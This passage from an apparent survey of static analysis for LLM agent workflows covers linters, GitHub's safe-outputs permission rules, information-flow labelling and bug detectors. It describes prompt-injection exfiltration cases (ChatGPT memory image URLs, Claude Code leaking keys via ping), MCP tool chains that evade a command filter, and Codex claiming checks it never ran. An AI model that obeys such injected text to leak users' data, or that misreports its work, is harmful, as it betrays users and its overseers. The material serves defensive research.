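To test how far real configurations can be checked in this way, Liu then ran a linter, a program that flags likely mistakes, on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. These are settings files, typically in YAML, that name an agent's model, prompt, tools and limits. The linter reported at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%). Liu calls these files "structurally incomplete", meaning that the file alone doesn't translate into a complete λ_A program. In 483 cases the file listed no tool for ending the loop, in 282 the prompt was empty, and in 51 there was no model.

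Incomplete files can belong to agents that work. More than half of the sample, 441 files, came from CrewAI, a framework in which developers define the tools in Python and the framework's code detects when a task is finished. Of the 483 configurations without a tool for ending the loop, 300 relied on a framework to end it, 95 had a limit on the number of rounds, and 88 had no visible way to stop.

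Liu checked 50 of the errors by hand, excluding those from CrewAI. The field was missing everywhere in 27 cases, while Python code or an environment variable supplied it in the other 23. This gives the linter a precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) of 54%, with an uncertainty range of 40% to 67%. Precision was lowest for empty prompts, where only 11 of 28 warnings were correct, because many developers keep their prompts in Python.

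Liu then extended the linter to read the Python code in the same repository. This removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. In a larger sample of 175 warnings that included CrewAI, the change raised precision from 51% to 100% but also removed one correct warning. The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu judged the CrewAI cases from knowledge of the framework and did not inspect each file.

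Liu calls the linter sound in the sense used for testing tools, meaning that every error it reports is a real defect. It can still have 46% false alarms because the proof covers the λ_A program, while the developer runs the file together with its Python code. We know less about the faults the linter misses. It found all 42 faults that Liu planted in ten working configurations, but they were all kinds that its rules look for.

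An analyzer can therefore conclude little about a workflow from a declarative settings file if half of the workflow is defined in code. It must also read the code, as Liu's extended linter does, or recover the whole workflow from the code.

### PayPal's language for shopping assistants

Ivan Daunis of PayPal designed a language that keeps more of the workflow in one place and describes it as a pipeline of steps (*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows*, 2025). A step can set a variable, repeat a smaller pipeline for each item in a list, choose between two pipelines, or call a model or function. A compiler checks that the blocks nest correctly, that every variable has a value before a step uses it, and that tool calls supply the required fields with the right types. It also reports circular dependencies and steps that can never run.

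The language does not allow unbounded recursion or arbitrary code. A workflow that searches for a laptop, for example, can loop over the products in the results, but the loop ends when the list does. Daunis accepts that developers sometimes need workarounds for these restrictions, but considers them worthwhile because they rule out whole classes of failure.

Two constructs bring back some of the freedom that the restrictions removed. `toolRequest` lets a model choose which tools to call from a set, so this step contains a free loop. An analyzer can't predict the order of the calls, but it can inspect each tool because the tools are themselves pipelines. Custom functions are a bigger gap because developers write them in an ordinary language such as Java, and they can call outside services and change any variable in the pipeline. In one of Daunis's examples, a pipeline passes a price and a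 region to `calculateTax` and then uses a variable named `tax`, which only the Java code sets. A checker that reads only the pipeline has to report `tax` as undefined or assume that the function sets it. A manifest for each function, listing the variables it sets and the hosts it contacts, would narrow this gap.

Daunis compared the language with an ordinary implementation on 1,000 customer sessions at PayPal. With the language, the task success rate was 89% rather than 78%, and the code was 220 lines rather than 850. These results are encouraging for developers, but they don't measure how many faults the compiler caught, and Daunis leaves proofs of termination and safety to future work. The system can also load a new pipeline from a database without a restart, which helps a team restore the old version when an assistant misbehaves. Daunis concedes that this reduces type safety somewhat.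 The checks would have to run again on every pipeline the system loads.

### What GitHub's compiler checks

GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a restricted format to the public. Its Agentic Workflows entered public preview on 11 June 2026, and GitHub (2026) quotes managers at Carvana and Marks & Spencer who use them. As GitHub's *How They Work* explains, a workflow file consists of a header with settings and a body with instructions in ordinary language. A small one could look like this:

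```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults, "api.example.com"]
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Read the new issue, look for older issues about the same fault,
and post a comment that links to them.
```

An issue is a bug report or request, and on a public project a stranger can write one. The compiler turns the header into a longer file for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Unlike λ_A or PayPal's pipelines, the format doesn't fix the order of the agent's steps. The body is a prompt for an agent that runs in a loop and chooses its own steps, within limits set by the header. GitHub chose those limits with a hostile agent in mind, and its *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that "an agent will try to read and write state that it shouldn't".

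The rule on permissions is simple. In strict mode, which is the default, a header that asks for `contents: write` doesn't compile, and GitHub's *Error Reference* tells the developer to declare an output instead. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives the rule as a formula that must hold for every workflow:

permissions(agent job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

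None of the agent's permissions may appear on the list of write permissions. A script can check this on the compiled file by comparing two short lists, and the result is exact regardless of the prompt or model. One notable exception is `id-token: write`, which lets a workflow request a short-lived credential for an outside cloud service. GitHub allows this because the permission can't change the repository. The credential's access depends on settings at the cloud provider, so the compiler only prints a reminder to check them.

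Strict mode requires an explicit network setting and rejects a bare `*`, which would allow every host. An additional MCP server that runs in a container needs its own list of hosts. The compiler passes the workflow's list to a firewall, as GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes, and the firewall enforces it. Each listed domain also admits all of its subdomains, so an entry can allow more than it appears to. The compiler also can't check whether strangers can collect data sent to a listed host.

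The agent has no write permission, so it has to request each change, and a separate job that has the permission carries it out. The header declares which kinds of request are possible and how many of each. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives default limits per run, such as one new issue, one comment and ten closed pull requests (a pull request is a proposed change to the code). An analyzer has to account for these defaults, because a header with no output section still lets the agent open one issue. A developer who wants to prevent this must write `create-issue: false`. *Safe Outputs* also lists an experimental output that merges pull requests after policy checks.

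The format also limits the loop. GitHub's *Frontmatter* gives default limits of 500 turns and 20 minutes. But a developer can replace either number with an expression evaluated only when the workflow starts, so the compiler can't determine the limit.

These checks cover what the agent may reach. GitHub's *Security Architecture* acknowledges that the compile-time layer "does not constrain runtime behavior", and none of the rules above tracks data from one place to another. Suppose a workflow may read a private repository and post one comment in a public one. It can pass every check because it has no forbidden permission, its hosts are on the list and its output is within the limit. The comment can still contain private code. GitHub relies on a second AI agent to inspect the comment before the separate job posts it. To find the problem before the run, an analyzer would have to take into account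 that the repository is private and the comment public, and determine that text can pass from one to the other.

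## How does an analyzer work out what a combination of tools may do?

GitHub's permission checks miss private code posted in a public comment because they don't track where data goes. An analyzer can find such leaks by first combining what each tool in a workflow can do and which hosts it can contact. It then follows labels such as "private" from the tools that supply the data to the places where the data could do harm. Both methods come from compiler research in the 1970s and 1980s.

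### Adding up effects and hosts

If a workflow can call the tools t₁ to tₙ, its possible effects and its network surface are two unions:

- effects(workflow) = effects(t₁) ∪ … ∪ effects(tₙ)
- hosts(workflow) = hosts(t₁) ∪ … ∪ hosts(tₙ)

The analyzer takes the union of the effects and hosts that the manifests list for every tool in the workflow, including the tools on both sides of a branch. A workflow that uses only `read_mail` and `post_message` from the sample manifests has the effects "read" and "send", and its tools can contact `mail.example.com` and `chat.example.com`. If the manifests are accurate, the union leaves nothing out, so this workflow cannot delete a file.

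Some programming languages compute such unions with a type-and-effect system. Gifford and Lucassen's *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (1986) started with a small, fixed set of effects. Lucassen's *Types and Effects* (1987) gave every expression a type, which describes its value, and an effect, which describes what else it may change, in order to find parts of a program that could safely run at the same time. Each effect also names a region, a set of memory locations, much as a manifest names hosts. In Wadler and Thiemann's *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, the effect of a function call is the union of the effects of working out which function to call, working out its argument, and running it. For an agent, these steps correspond to choosing a tool, preparing its arguments and running it.

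Lucassen also faced a problem that free agent loops share. Earlier methods needed to know in advance which routines would call which, but when a program passes routines around as values, this may not be settled until it runs. Lucassen had programmers declare the effects of each routine, so that the compiler only had to verify the declarations. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) lets a routine's declared effect depend on the routines it receives. Similarly, the manifest for a tool that retries other tools could list its effects as whatever effects those tools have. But a workflow analyzer often has only the manifest, so it can't check each declaration against the code as Lucassen's compiler could.

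The union of the tools' effects and hosts doesn't show what a workflow does with the data. A workflow that reads someone's mail and posts "Good morning" has the same effects and hosts as one that posts the mail.

### Following labels from sources to sinks

A source is a place where labelled data enters a workflow, and a sink is a place where that data could cause harm. If the only labels are "private" and "untrusted", each piece of data carries one of four sets: ∅ (no labels), {private}, {untrusted} or {private, untrusted}. When a step combines two pieces of data, the result carries the union of their labels.

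Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, provided the mathematical framework. In a lattice, any two elements have a join, which is the smallest element that includes both. Here the elements are the four sets and the join is set union, so {private} joined with {untrusted} is {private, untrusted}. The analyzer then works as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from one step to another if the first step's output can reach the second step's input or decide whether the second step runs.
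2. Give each tool's output the labels in its manifest.
3. Add to each step's output the labels on all arrows that lead to the step.
4. Repeat the third instruction until a complete pass changes nothing.
5. At each sink, compare the labels that arrive with the labels that the policy permits.

If S(v) stands for the labels that step v introduces itself, the result is the smallest solution of

L(v) = S(v) ∪ L(u₁) ∪ … ∪ L(uₘ),

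where u₁ to uₘ are the steps with arrows to v. A sink passes if the set of labels that arrives is a subset of the permitted set.

The analyzer has to make repeated passes because a workflow can contain loops, such as one that sends a summary back to the model for rewriting. The repetition always ends because the analyzer only adds labels, and each step can gain at most two. A workflow with ten steps allows at most 20 additions, so the analyzer needs at most 21 passes, including a last one that changes nothing. The order in which it visits the steps affects the number of passes but not the result.

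Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, built this kind of check into a compiler. For the assignment `c := a*2 + b`, the compiler joins the labels of `a` and `b` and compares the result with the label of `c`, instead of comparing each source separately. They proved that the compiler certifies only secure programs, but accepted that it would also reject some secure ones, such as a program that copies a secret only if `x` is both zero and not zero.

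Arrows for decisions are easy to overlook. Suppose a workflow contains these two steps:

```
answer = model("Does any message mention layoffs?", mail), one of: yes, no
if answer is yes: post_message("#news", "Meeting at noon")
```

The posted text is a constant without labels, but anyone who knows the workflow can infer from the post that the answer was yes, or from its absence that the answer was no. Denning and Denning call this an implicit flow. The analyzer handles it by treating the condition as an input to every step in the branch. It can do this even for a branch that never runs, whereas a monitor that follows only executed steps has nothing to label when the workflow skips the post.

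### What the policy permits

The policy for the sample tools could be:

| Tool | What the analyzer checks | Permitted labels |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | decision to call, `url` | untrusted |
| `post_message` | decision to call, `channel`, `text` | untrusted |
| `save_file` | decision to call, `name` | none |
| `save_file` | `content` | private, untrusted |
| `read_mail` | decision to call, `query` | private, untrusted |

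The first two rows keep private data from reaching the web or the chat channel. The third prevents a stranger's text from influencing whether `save_file` replaces a file and which file it replaces. The mail server already stores the mail, so the last row permits both labels.

Some organisations will find the ban on private posts too strict. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks labels while an agent runs. One of its policy options allows a call to release private data if nothing untrusted has influenced the call, since the release is then presumably intentional. With this option, an agent could post a private salary table at the user's request, but not if it had already read a stranger's email. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to a command shell for agents, discusses the same option.

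Costa and colleagues also describe a finer label that lists who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document and Ben, Chen and Dina may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. The workflow can post this summary in a channel if Ben and Chen are the only members. This label is more precise than "private", but somebody has to keep the lists and channel memberships up to date.

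### The rule for model calls

A model can copy, translate or encode any part of its input, and any sentence in the input can influence its answer. The analyzer can't predict which parts will matter. To remain sound, it has to assume that the output, the choice of tool and every argument depend on everything in the model's context:

L(output) = L(chosen tool) = L(each argument) = L(c₁) ∪ … ∪ L(cₖ),

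where c₁ to cₖ are the items in the context, including instructions, documents, earlier messages, tool results and anything from the application's memory.

Costa and colleagues first apply this rule to a basic agent, which keeps one label for the whole conversation and joins the label of each new message to it. They designed FIDES to be less restrictive by keeping a result out of the conversation when it would add labels. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, applies the same rule to a separate model that processes untrusted data. The summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted, so an attacker can't get an instruction treated as trusted by having a model rephrase it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and says that for now we can only assume the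 output carries the union of the input labels.

Denning and Denning describe older systems that treated a running program as a unit and assumed that each output depended on every input. Their own compiler was more precise because it tracked which variables went into each result. The code around a model call shows only the call's inputs and outputs, so the analyzer must return to the older, less precise assumption for that step.

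In the earlier workflow, a model chooses between posting a page's summary and saving it. The page is untrusted, so the model's choice is too, and the analyzer reports that a stranger may cause `save_file` to replace an older `page.txt`. If `save_file` rejected names already in use, there would be no reason for that rule.

Tool descriptions are also part of the context. Costa and colleagues assume they are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a company's own tools. But the analyzer should label descriptions from an unknown publisher's server "untrusted", because they could contain an injected instruction.

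### Four workflows from the same four tools

The steps in each of the first three workflows below run in a fixed order. `as_text` is a built-in step that turns the list of messages into text and keeps its labels.

```
(a)  page    = fetch_page("https://example.org/news")
     summary = model("Summarise this page.", page)
     post_message("#news", summary)

(b)  mail    = read_mail("today")
     page    = fetch_page("https://example.org/news")
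     summary = model("Summarise the mail and the page.", mail, page)
     post_message("#news", summary)

(c)  mail    = read_mail("today")
     save_file("mail.txt", as_text(mail))
     page    = fetch_page("https://example.org/news")
     summary = model("Summarise this page.", page)
     post_message("#news", summary)
```

Workflow (d) is a free loop in which a model may call any of the four tools, in any order, and reads every result. The table assumes the model runs on the user's own machine. If the model were remote, its input would be another sink, and the policy would need a rule on whether mail may go there.

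| | (a) Page only | (b) Mail and page together | (c) Separate contexts | (d) Free loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of `read_mail` | – | private, untrusted | private, untrusted | private, untrusted |
| `url` for `fetch_page` | none | none | none | private, untrusted |
| Output of `fetch_page` | untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | private, untrusted |
| Output of the model | untrusted | private, untrusted | untrusted | private, untrusted |
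| `name` for `save_file` | – | – | none | private, untrusted |
| `content` for `save_file` | – | – | private, untrusted | private, untrusted |
| `text` for `post_message` | untrusted | private, untrusted | untrusted | private, untrusted |
| Effects | read, send | read, send | read, write, delete, send | read, write, delete, send |
| Hosts | example.org, chat.example.com | example.org, mail.example.com, chat.example.com | example.org, mail.example.com, chat.example.com | any host |
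| Result | passes | private data may reach the channel | passes | warnings for `fetch_page`, `save_file` and `post_message` |

Workflow (a) passes because the policy lets untrusted text into the channel. The post may still contain a false claim from the page. A team could prevent this by removing "untrusted" from the permitted labels, but then no summary of a public page would pass.

In (b), the analyzer reports that private data may reach the channel. Adding "Do not quote the mail" to the prompt wouldn't change the result, because a sentence injected into the page or the mail could override that instruction.

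Workflow (c) uses one more tool than (b) and can write and delete as well as read and send, yet it passes because no arrow leads from the mail to the model call or the post. A reviewer who looked only at the combined effects would consider (c) more dangerous than (b).

The result for (c) depends on what happens to the saved file. If a developer later adds a tool that reads `notes/` and declares no labels, the mail loses its labels, and another workflow could post it without a warning. FIDES avoids this by labelling stored data as well as messages. A static analyzer can do the same by treating the folder as a step in the graph, with an arrow from every tool that writes to it and an arrow to every tool that reads it.

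### When the model chooses the web address

The fixed address in (a) carries no labels, and it narrows the hosts that `fetch_page` may contact to `example.org`. Now suppose the address comes from a newsletter:

```
mail    = read_mail("newsletter")
url     = model("Which page does the newsletter recommend?", mail), a web address
page    = fetch_page(url)
summary = model("Summarise this page.", page)
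post_message("#news", summary)
```

The rule for model calls makes `url` private and untrusted. The policy doesn't permit private data in `url`, so the analyzer warns about `fetch_page`. The possible hosts also grow from one website to the entire web. An injected instruction could make the model put the subject line of an invoice into the address, as in the leak from two read-only tools.

The analyzer also warns about the post, even though the second model call reads only a public page. If the newsletter recommended one of two pages, a reader could tell from the summary which one it was. The analyzer therefore passes the labels of `url` on to the output of `fetch_page`.

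Denning and Denning found the same problem in arrays, which are numbered lists of values. If every entry of an array `a` is zero and a program runs `a[i] := 1`, anyone who can read the array can find the 1 and learn the value of `i`. Their compiler therefore checks the position as well as the value stored there. A web address can reveal information in the same way, because the site's owner can read it in the request log.

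*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two real attacks of this kind. In the first, an injected instruction entered the memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. The app then displayed an invisible image whose address contained the user's data, and requesting the image sent the data to the attacker's server. In the second, an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and run `ping`, a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. The keys were part of the host name given to `ping`, so looking up the name leaked them. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data, but not before `ping`. To find these flows, an analyzer would need to treat image addresses and host names as sinks.

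The developer can prevent the leak by taking the address from the user's request, which has no labels, or by letting the model pick from a fixed list. With four addresses on the list, the choice reveals at most two bits of the mail. The choice is still labeled private and untrusted, so the policy needs an exception for such small amounts of information. FIDES records the type of a value next to its labels, so its policy can accept a yes/no answer where it would reject a string.

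Following links is less risky when the context contains only public pages, because the address is then untrusted but not private, and the policy permits following it. But an analyzer that looks only at the tools can miss private data in the context. In Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, that data came from the application's memory.

### Why a free loop connects everything

The model in (d) starts with only the user's task in its context, so its first call carries no labels. The analyzer can't determine which tool the model will call first, so it must allow for `read_mail`. The result of `read_mail` adds both labels to the context, and every later argument inherits them. Another pass changes nothing, and the two sources, `read_mail` and `fetch_page`, are connected to all six arguments of the four tools.

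For a free loop like this one, label propagation does little more than check whether the listed tools together meet Willison's three conditions. If they do, the analyzer reports possible data theft. The prompt, the task and the order of the tools in the list don't affect the result.

The warnings are correct, since nothing in the loop prevents a run in which the model reads the mail and posts it. They don't help a developer much, because every agent with these tools gets the same ones. A larger loop with ten private sources and eight tools that can send data could produce 80 warnings with one cause, so the analyzer should probably report the loop once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this effect "label explosion", and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses the older term "label creep".

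False alarms appear when a developer adds a safeguard that the analyzer doesn't represent. Suppose the loop's code removes `fetch_page` and `post_message` from the tool list as soon as the model has read any mail. No run can then post the mail or put it in an address, but an analyzer with a single label for the whole loop still reports both. It could avoid this by taking the order of calls into account, with one label for the loop before the first call to `read_mail` and another for after.

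Removing a tool is simpler. Without `read_mail`, the context can become untrusted but not private, if nothing else in it is private. The warnings about `fetch_page` and `post_message` disappear, leaving only the one about `save_file`.

Developers can also separate contexts inside an agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive, and points to Willison's Dual LLM pattern as a remedy. One model plans and calls tools but receives only the names of variables that hold untrusted results. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contents and puts its answer in another variable. Strangers' text never enters the planner's context, so it cannot influence the decision to replace a file. A static analyzer still has to warn that the planner may pass the mail to `post_message`, because it can't determine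 which variable the planner will choose. The planner would do this only by mistake or at the user's request.

Some researchers try to make the rule for model calls less strict. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, so the new response needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or changing inputs and measuring how the agent's actions change. Both methods need the actual messages, so they can help a run-time monitor but not an analyzer that works before the run.

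### Tool chains in 10,121 MCP servers

The four workflows use complete manifests, which few real tools have. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous tool combinations by reading source code instead of manifests. They collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025 and built an analyzer called SCAN-MCP.

SCAN-MCP finds the code behind each tool and has a language model list the tool's sources and sinks. For each ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition the second needs. The connection may run through a file or a database record, so it may not appear as a call in the code. Finally, an ordinary program searches the resulting graph for chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in an operation that could harm the server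 or expose data.

SCAN-MCP avoids the label explosion of the free loop by connecting two tools only if the model finds a plausible link. In a sample of 100 servers, the model rejected 7,785 of 9,871 possible connections, and about 98% of those it kept were correct. However, the search is unsound, because it can't find any chain that depends on a connection the model missed.

In one chain, the first tool runs commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, and the second tool writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to save a script containing `rm` and the first to run it. The first tool allows this because it checks only the script's name. Another chain opens an attacker's website in a browser, clicks its upload button and uploads a private file from the user's computer. The maintainers of a widely used browser server at first considered a report of this chain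 out of scope, but changed how the server handles uploaded files about two weeks later.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. The reports are the analyzer's predictions, and some overlap. Grouping reports with the same final tool and kind of fault leaves 6,848 groups of chains.

Zha and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 reports, drawn in proportion to the marketplaces and programming languages in the collection. An analyst ran the tools in an isolated virtual machine to see whether the predicted effect occurred. It did in 124 cases (83%): 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. The other 26 include some that the analyst couldn't test properly, for example because a login or a storage service was missing.

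A confirmed chain might still contain unnecessary steps. If the last tool could cause the damage by itself, an ordinary review of that tool would be enough. Zha and colleagues therefore ran a control for each of the 19 chains. They restored the same clean starting state, left the attacker's privileges unchanged, and called only the final tool, with valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The damage did not occur in any of these controls.

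This is good evidence that the combination matters, though an untried input might have worked on the final tool alone. The control also removes all earlier steps at once, so it doesn't show whether every earlier step was necessary in the nine of the 20 reported chains that had three or four tools.

The sample is weaker evidence of how common such chains are. If the 20 reports were independent, 19 confirmations would be compatible with a true confirmation rate between about 76% and 99%. But the 19 chains came from only nine servers, and chains on the same server may share a fault, so the uncertainty is greater. All 20 reports concerned servers written in Python or TypeScript. None came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection.

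The standard version of SCAN-MCP also missed at least eight chains. When Zha and colleagues turned off the filters that discard poorly supported reports, the analyst confirmed 27 chains on the same 100 servers, including the original 19, but only 32% of reports were correct. Three existing scanners reported no chains because they examine each tool separately. A language model that read the code without SCAN-MCP's other steps found six.

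SCAN-MCP's most important gap is that it looks for chains only within one server, while users often combine several. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe an attack that used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code. Nobody can test every combination of 10,121 servers, but users could test the combinations they use. With five servers of ten tools each, the tools form 2,450 ordered pairs, and asking about every pair would cost about a dollar at the rate Zha and colleagues measured. With accurate manifests, label propagation wouldn't need these questions, and it would treat tools from different servers the same way as tools from one.

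## Which workflow defects can be found before deployment?

An analyzer can follow labels through a workflow only if it knows which steps exist and how data passes between them. The small workflow files used so far state this openly. Many developers, however, build agents in Python with a framework, a library that runs the steps and moves data from one to the next. In LangGraph, a widely used framework, the connections in a research workflow could look like this:

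```python
flow.add_edge(START, "research")
flow.add_edge("research", "analyse")
flow.add_edge("analyse", "verify")
flow.add_edge("verify", "analyse")
```

This workflow can never finish, because `verify` always returns to `analyse` and no transition leads out of the pair. LangGraph compiles it without an error or warning. A general-purpose analyzer can't detect the defect either, because it finds only four calls to the same library function with different string arguments and doesn't recognize that each call defines a transition between two steps.

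### Recovering the graph from framework code

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, an analyzer that finds workflow defects before deployment. The framework builds the workflow object, and APSIS reads the graph of steps and arrows from that object without starting the workflow. The graph therefore matches what the framework will run, but this method requires installing the project first.

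Other analyzers read only the source code, which makes it practical to examine thousands of projects, but they have to work out what each name refers to. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent whose tool list contains `send_email`. Their analyzer traces the name back to the line that defines the tool, where it finds a setting that requires approval for every call.

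Each framework needs its own translation into a graph of steps and arrows. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes four. LangGraph has explicit arrows, while CrewAI has a list of tasks and a setting for how to process them. In AutoGen, the order of the agents in a group chat determines the arrows, and Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside one another. The paper's extractors recovered every step and arrow correctly in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for framework objects, which are less messy than real projects.

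When the model chooses the next step during the run, APSIS draws an arrow to every target it can identify and assumes the model could choose any of them, just as the earlier analyses assumed that any branch could be taken.

### Two bugs as logical rules

APSIS stores the workflow as a list of facts. Every step has a kind, such as agent, tool, router or human. Every arrow between steps has one of six types: it can pass data, pass control, represent a conditional branch, give a tool to an agent, hand a task to another agent, or start a nested workflow. Steps can also share data through named slots called channels. A channel's reducer determines what happens when two steps write to it at the same time. Behavioral labels record things the arrows don't show, such as whether a step needs a certain input before it can start.

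A bug pattern is a rule over these facts. In the slightly simplified rules below, ⇐ means "if" and a comma means "and". The first two determine which steps can lead to which others, and the third describes an endless loop:

- reaches(u, v) ⇐ edge(u, v)
- reaches(u, v) ⇐ edge(u, w), reaches(w, v)
- runaway(C) ⇐ cycle(C), not bounded(C)

`cycle(C)` means that C is a largest possible group of steps that can all reach one another, and `bounded(C)` means that the group has a valid exit. In the research workflow, `analyse` and `verify` form such a group because they can reach each other. `research` is outside it because no path leads back to that step. No arrow leaves the group, so the rule reports both of its steps, which shows the developer where to add an exit.

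Frameworks differ in what counts as a valid exit from a loop. Some visual editors require a special loop component, while in frameworks that start a step when its data arrives, an arrow out of the loop can be enough. Chen and colleagues took the example from a published account of a workflow that cost $47,000, when a run with a proper limit should have cost less than $50. LangGraph also has a recursion limit that can stop a run with an error, but the wasted calls made before then still cost money.

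The second bug involves a channel. Suppose `plan` starts two searches in parallel, `search_a` and `search_b`. Both write their findings to a channel called `notes`, and a step called `merge` then reads it. The developer hasn't chosen a reducer, so the channel keeps only the last value. Two more rules find the problem:

- concurrent(u, v) ⇐ u ≠ v, not reaches(u, v), not reaches(v, u)
- lost_write(c) ⇐ reducer(c, last value), writes(u, c), writes(v, c), concurrent(u, v)

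Neither search leads to the other, so they count as concurrent. Both write to `notes`, which keeps only the last value, so the rule reports `notes`. The developer can fix this with a reducer that joins the two lists. The fix leaves the arrows unchanged, so an analyzer that checked only the graph's shape could not distinguish the two versions.

The published definition of "concurrent" is only approximate. If a router starts one search or the other but never both, the two still count as concurrent, and the rule raises a false alarm. If `merge` leads back to `plan` for another round, `search_a` reaches `search_b` through `merge` and `plan`, so the rule treats the searches as ordered and misses a real conflict. Adding every possible arrow can therefore suppress a correct warning, because an extra arrow can make a "not reaches" condition false or give a loop an exit that no run can take.

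### What APSIS found

Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. About a quarter of these were structural, such as endless loops. The rest were behavioral, such as lost writes, and can't be detected from the shape of the workflow graph. They used 31 of the reports to derive six categories and write twelve detectors.

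They then tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows from six frameworks, each paired with its fixed version. A perfect analyzer would warn about every buggy version and no fixed one. The table gives the share of buggy workflows that APSIS reported, first with only its structural rules and then with all of them:

| Category | Example | Structural rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step waits for an input that never comes | 24% | 81% |
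| Broken data handoffs | No later step accepts the type a step sends | 79% | 84% |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a step that doesn't exist | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps overwrite each other's results | 31% | 81% |
| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow never receives its input | 77% | 85% |
| Role and interrupt violations | A coordinator has tools of its own | 78% | 89% |
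| All | | 50% | 84% |

The behavioral rules found 46 bugs that the structural rules missed. But if three quarters of bugs can't be seen in the graph's shape, it is odd that the structural rules found half of them. They even found 78% of role and interrupt violations, which Chen and colleagues call the most purely behavioral category. The scoring may explain this, because any detector that fires gets credit for the bug, even if it was written for a different fault.

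Overall, APSIS flagged 113 of the 135 buggy workflows (84% recall) and 11 of the 135 fixed ones, so its precision was 91% (113 of 124). This figure depends on half the test set being buggy. If only one workflow in ten had a bug of this kind and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 53%. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the test set excluded the 31 reports that the detectors were based on.

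The evaluation compared APSIS with three kinds of alternatives. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 buggy workflows. CodeQL, GitHub's general-purpose code analyzer, found about 7% of them, and 17% after the researchers extended it to read the workflow graphs. Language models acting as judges found 77% to 88%, but flagged 49% to 67% of the fixed versions. When the models also had to name the right defect category, they found 39% to 44%.

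The comparison somewhat understates how many faults the validators catch, because developers are less likely to report a fault that the framework has already caught. The judges had to give a separate verdict on each of the six categories, so they had six chances to raise a false alarm about a clean workflow. The models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) are also no longer the newest, and newer ones may do better.

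The strongest evidence that APSIS is useful comes from outside the benchmark, where Chen and colleagues ran it on more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 new bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One bug, in an example from NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, loses a write only when a batch is large enough for several summaries to finish at once. Others could affect safety directly. In one project, all customers shared a single in-memory store, and a person's approval could resume the wrong run. Chen and colleagues don't report how many warnings were wrong, so the tool's precision on ordinary projects can't be calculated from these results.

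### Bugs without a static signature

The benchmark includes a bug only if it lies in the workflow's wiring, the recovered graph differs between the buggy and fixed versions, and the maintainers accepted the fix. These conditions make the test reproducible, but they also select bugs that this kind of analyzer could in principle find. The 84% is therefore a share of detectable bugs, and it doesn't measure what share of an agent's failures APSIS would prevent.

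Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied failures that such a benchmark largely leaves out. They read 3,037 widely discussed bug reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them (8.4%), the failure occurred only after the model responded in a particular way. The most common symptom, in 108 cases, was a wrong result with no error message. In one, Codex described browser checks it had supposedly run, although it had no access to the tools and the log contained no such calls.

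Static analysis could still help with some of these failures. In another report, an agent started a sub-agent to do part of a job, but the sub-agent ignored its instructions, behaved like the main agent, and started further sub-agents. An analyzer could have warned that sub-agents were able to start others without a limit, although it could not have predicted that the model would behave this way.

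### Checking that approval comes before deletion

Whether a deletion is acceptable may depend on what happened earlier in the run. To check the rule "a person approves before any deletion", an analyzer has to remember whether an approval has occurred while it follows the arrows. A finite automaton can provide this memory. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur:

| Current state | After `approve` | After `delete` | After any other step |
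|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose a clean-up workflow has a step called `find` that looks for old files. A router then sends large files to `approve` and small ones straight to `delete`. After `approve`, the large files also go to `delete`. The analyzer starts at `find` in the state "waiting" and follows every arrow, updating the state at each step:

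1. After `find` and `router`, the state is still "waiting".
2. On the branch for large files, `approve` changes it to "approved", so the deletion is allowed.
3. On the branch for small files, `delete` occurs in the state "waiting", which leads to "violated".

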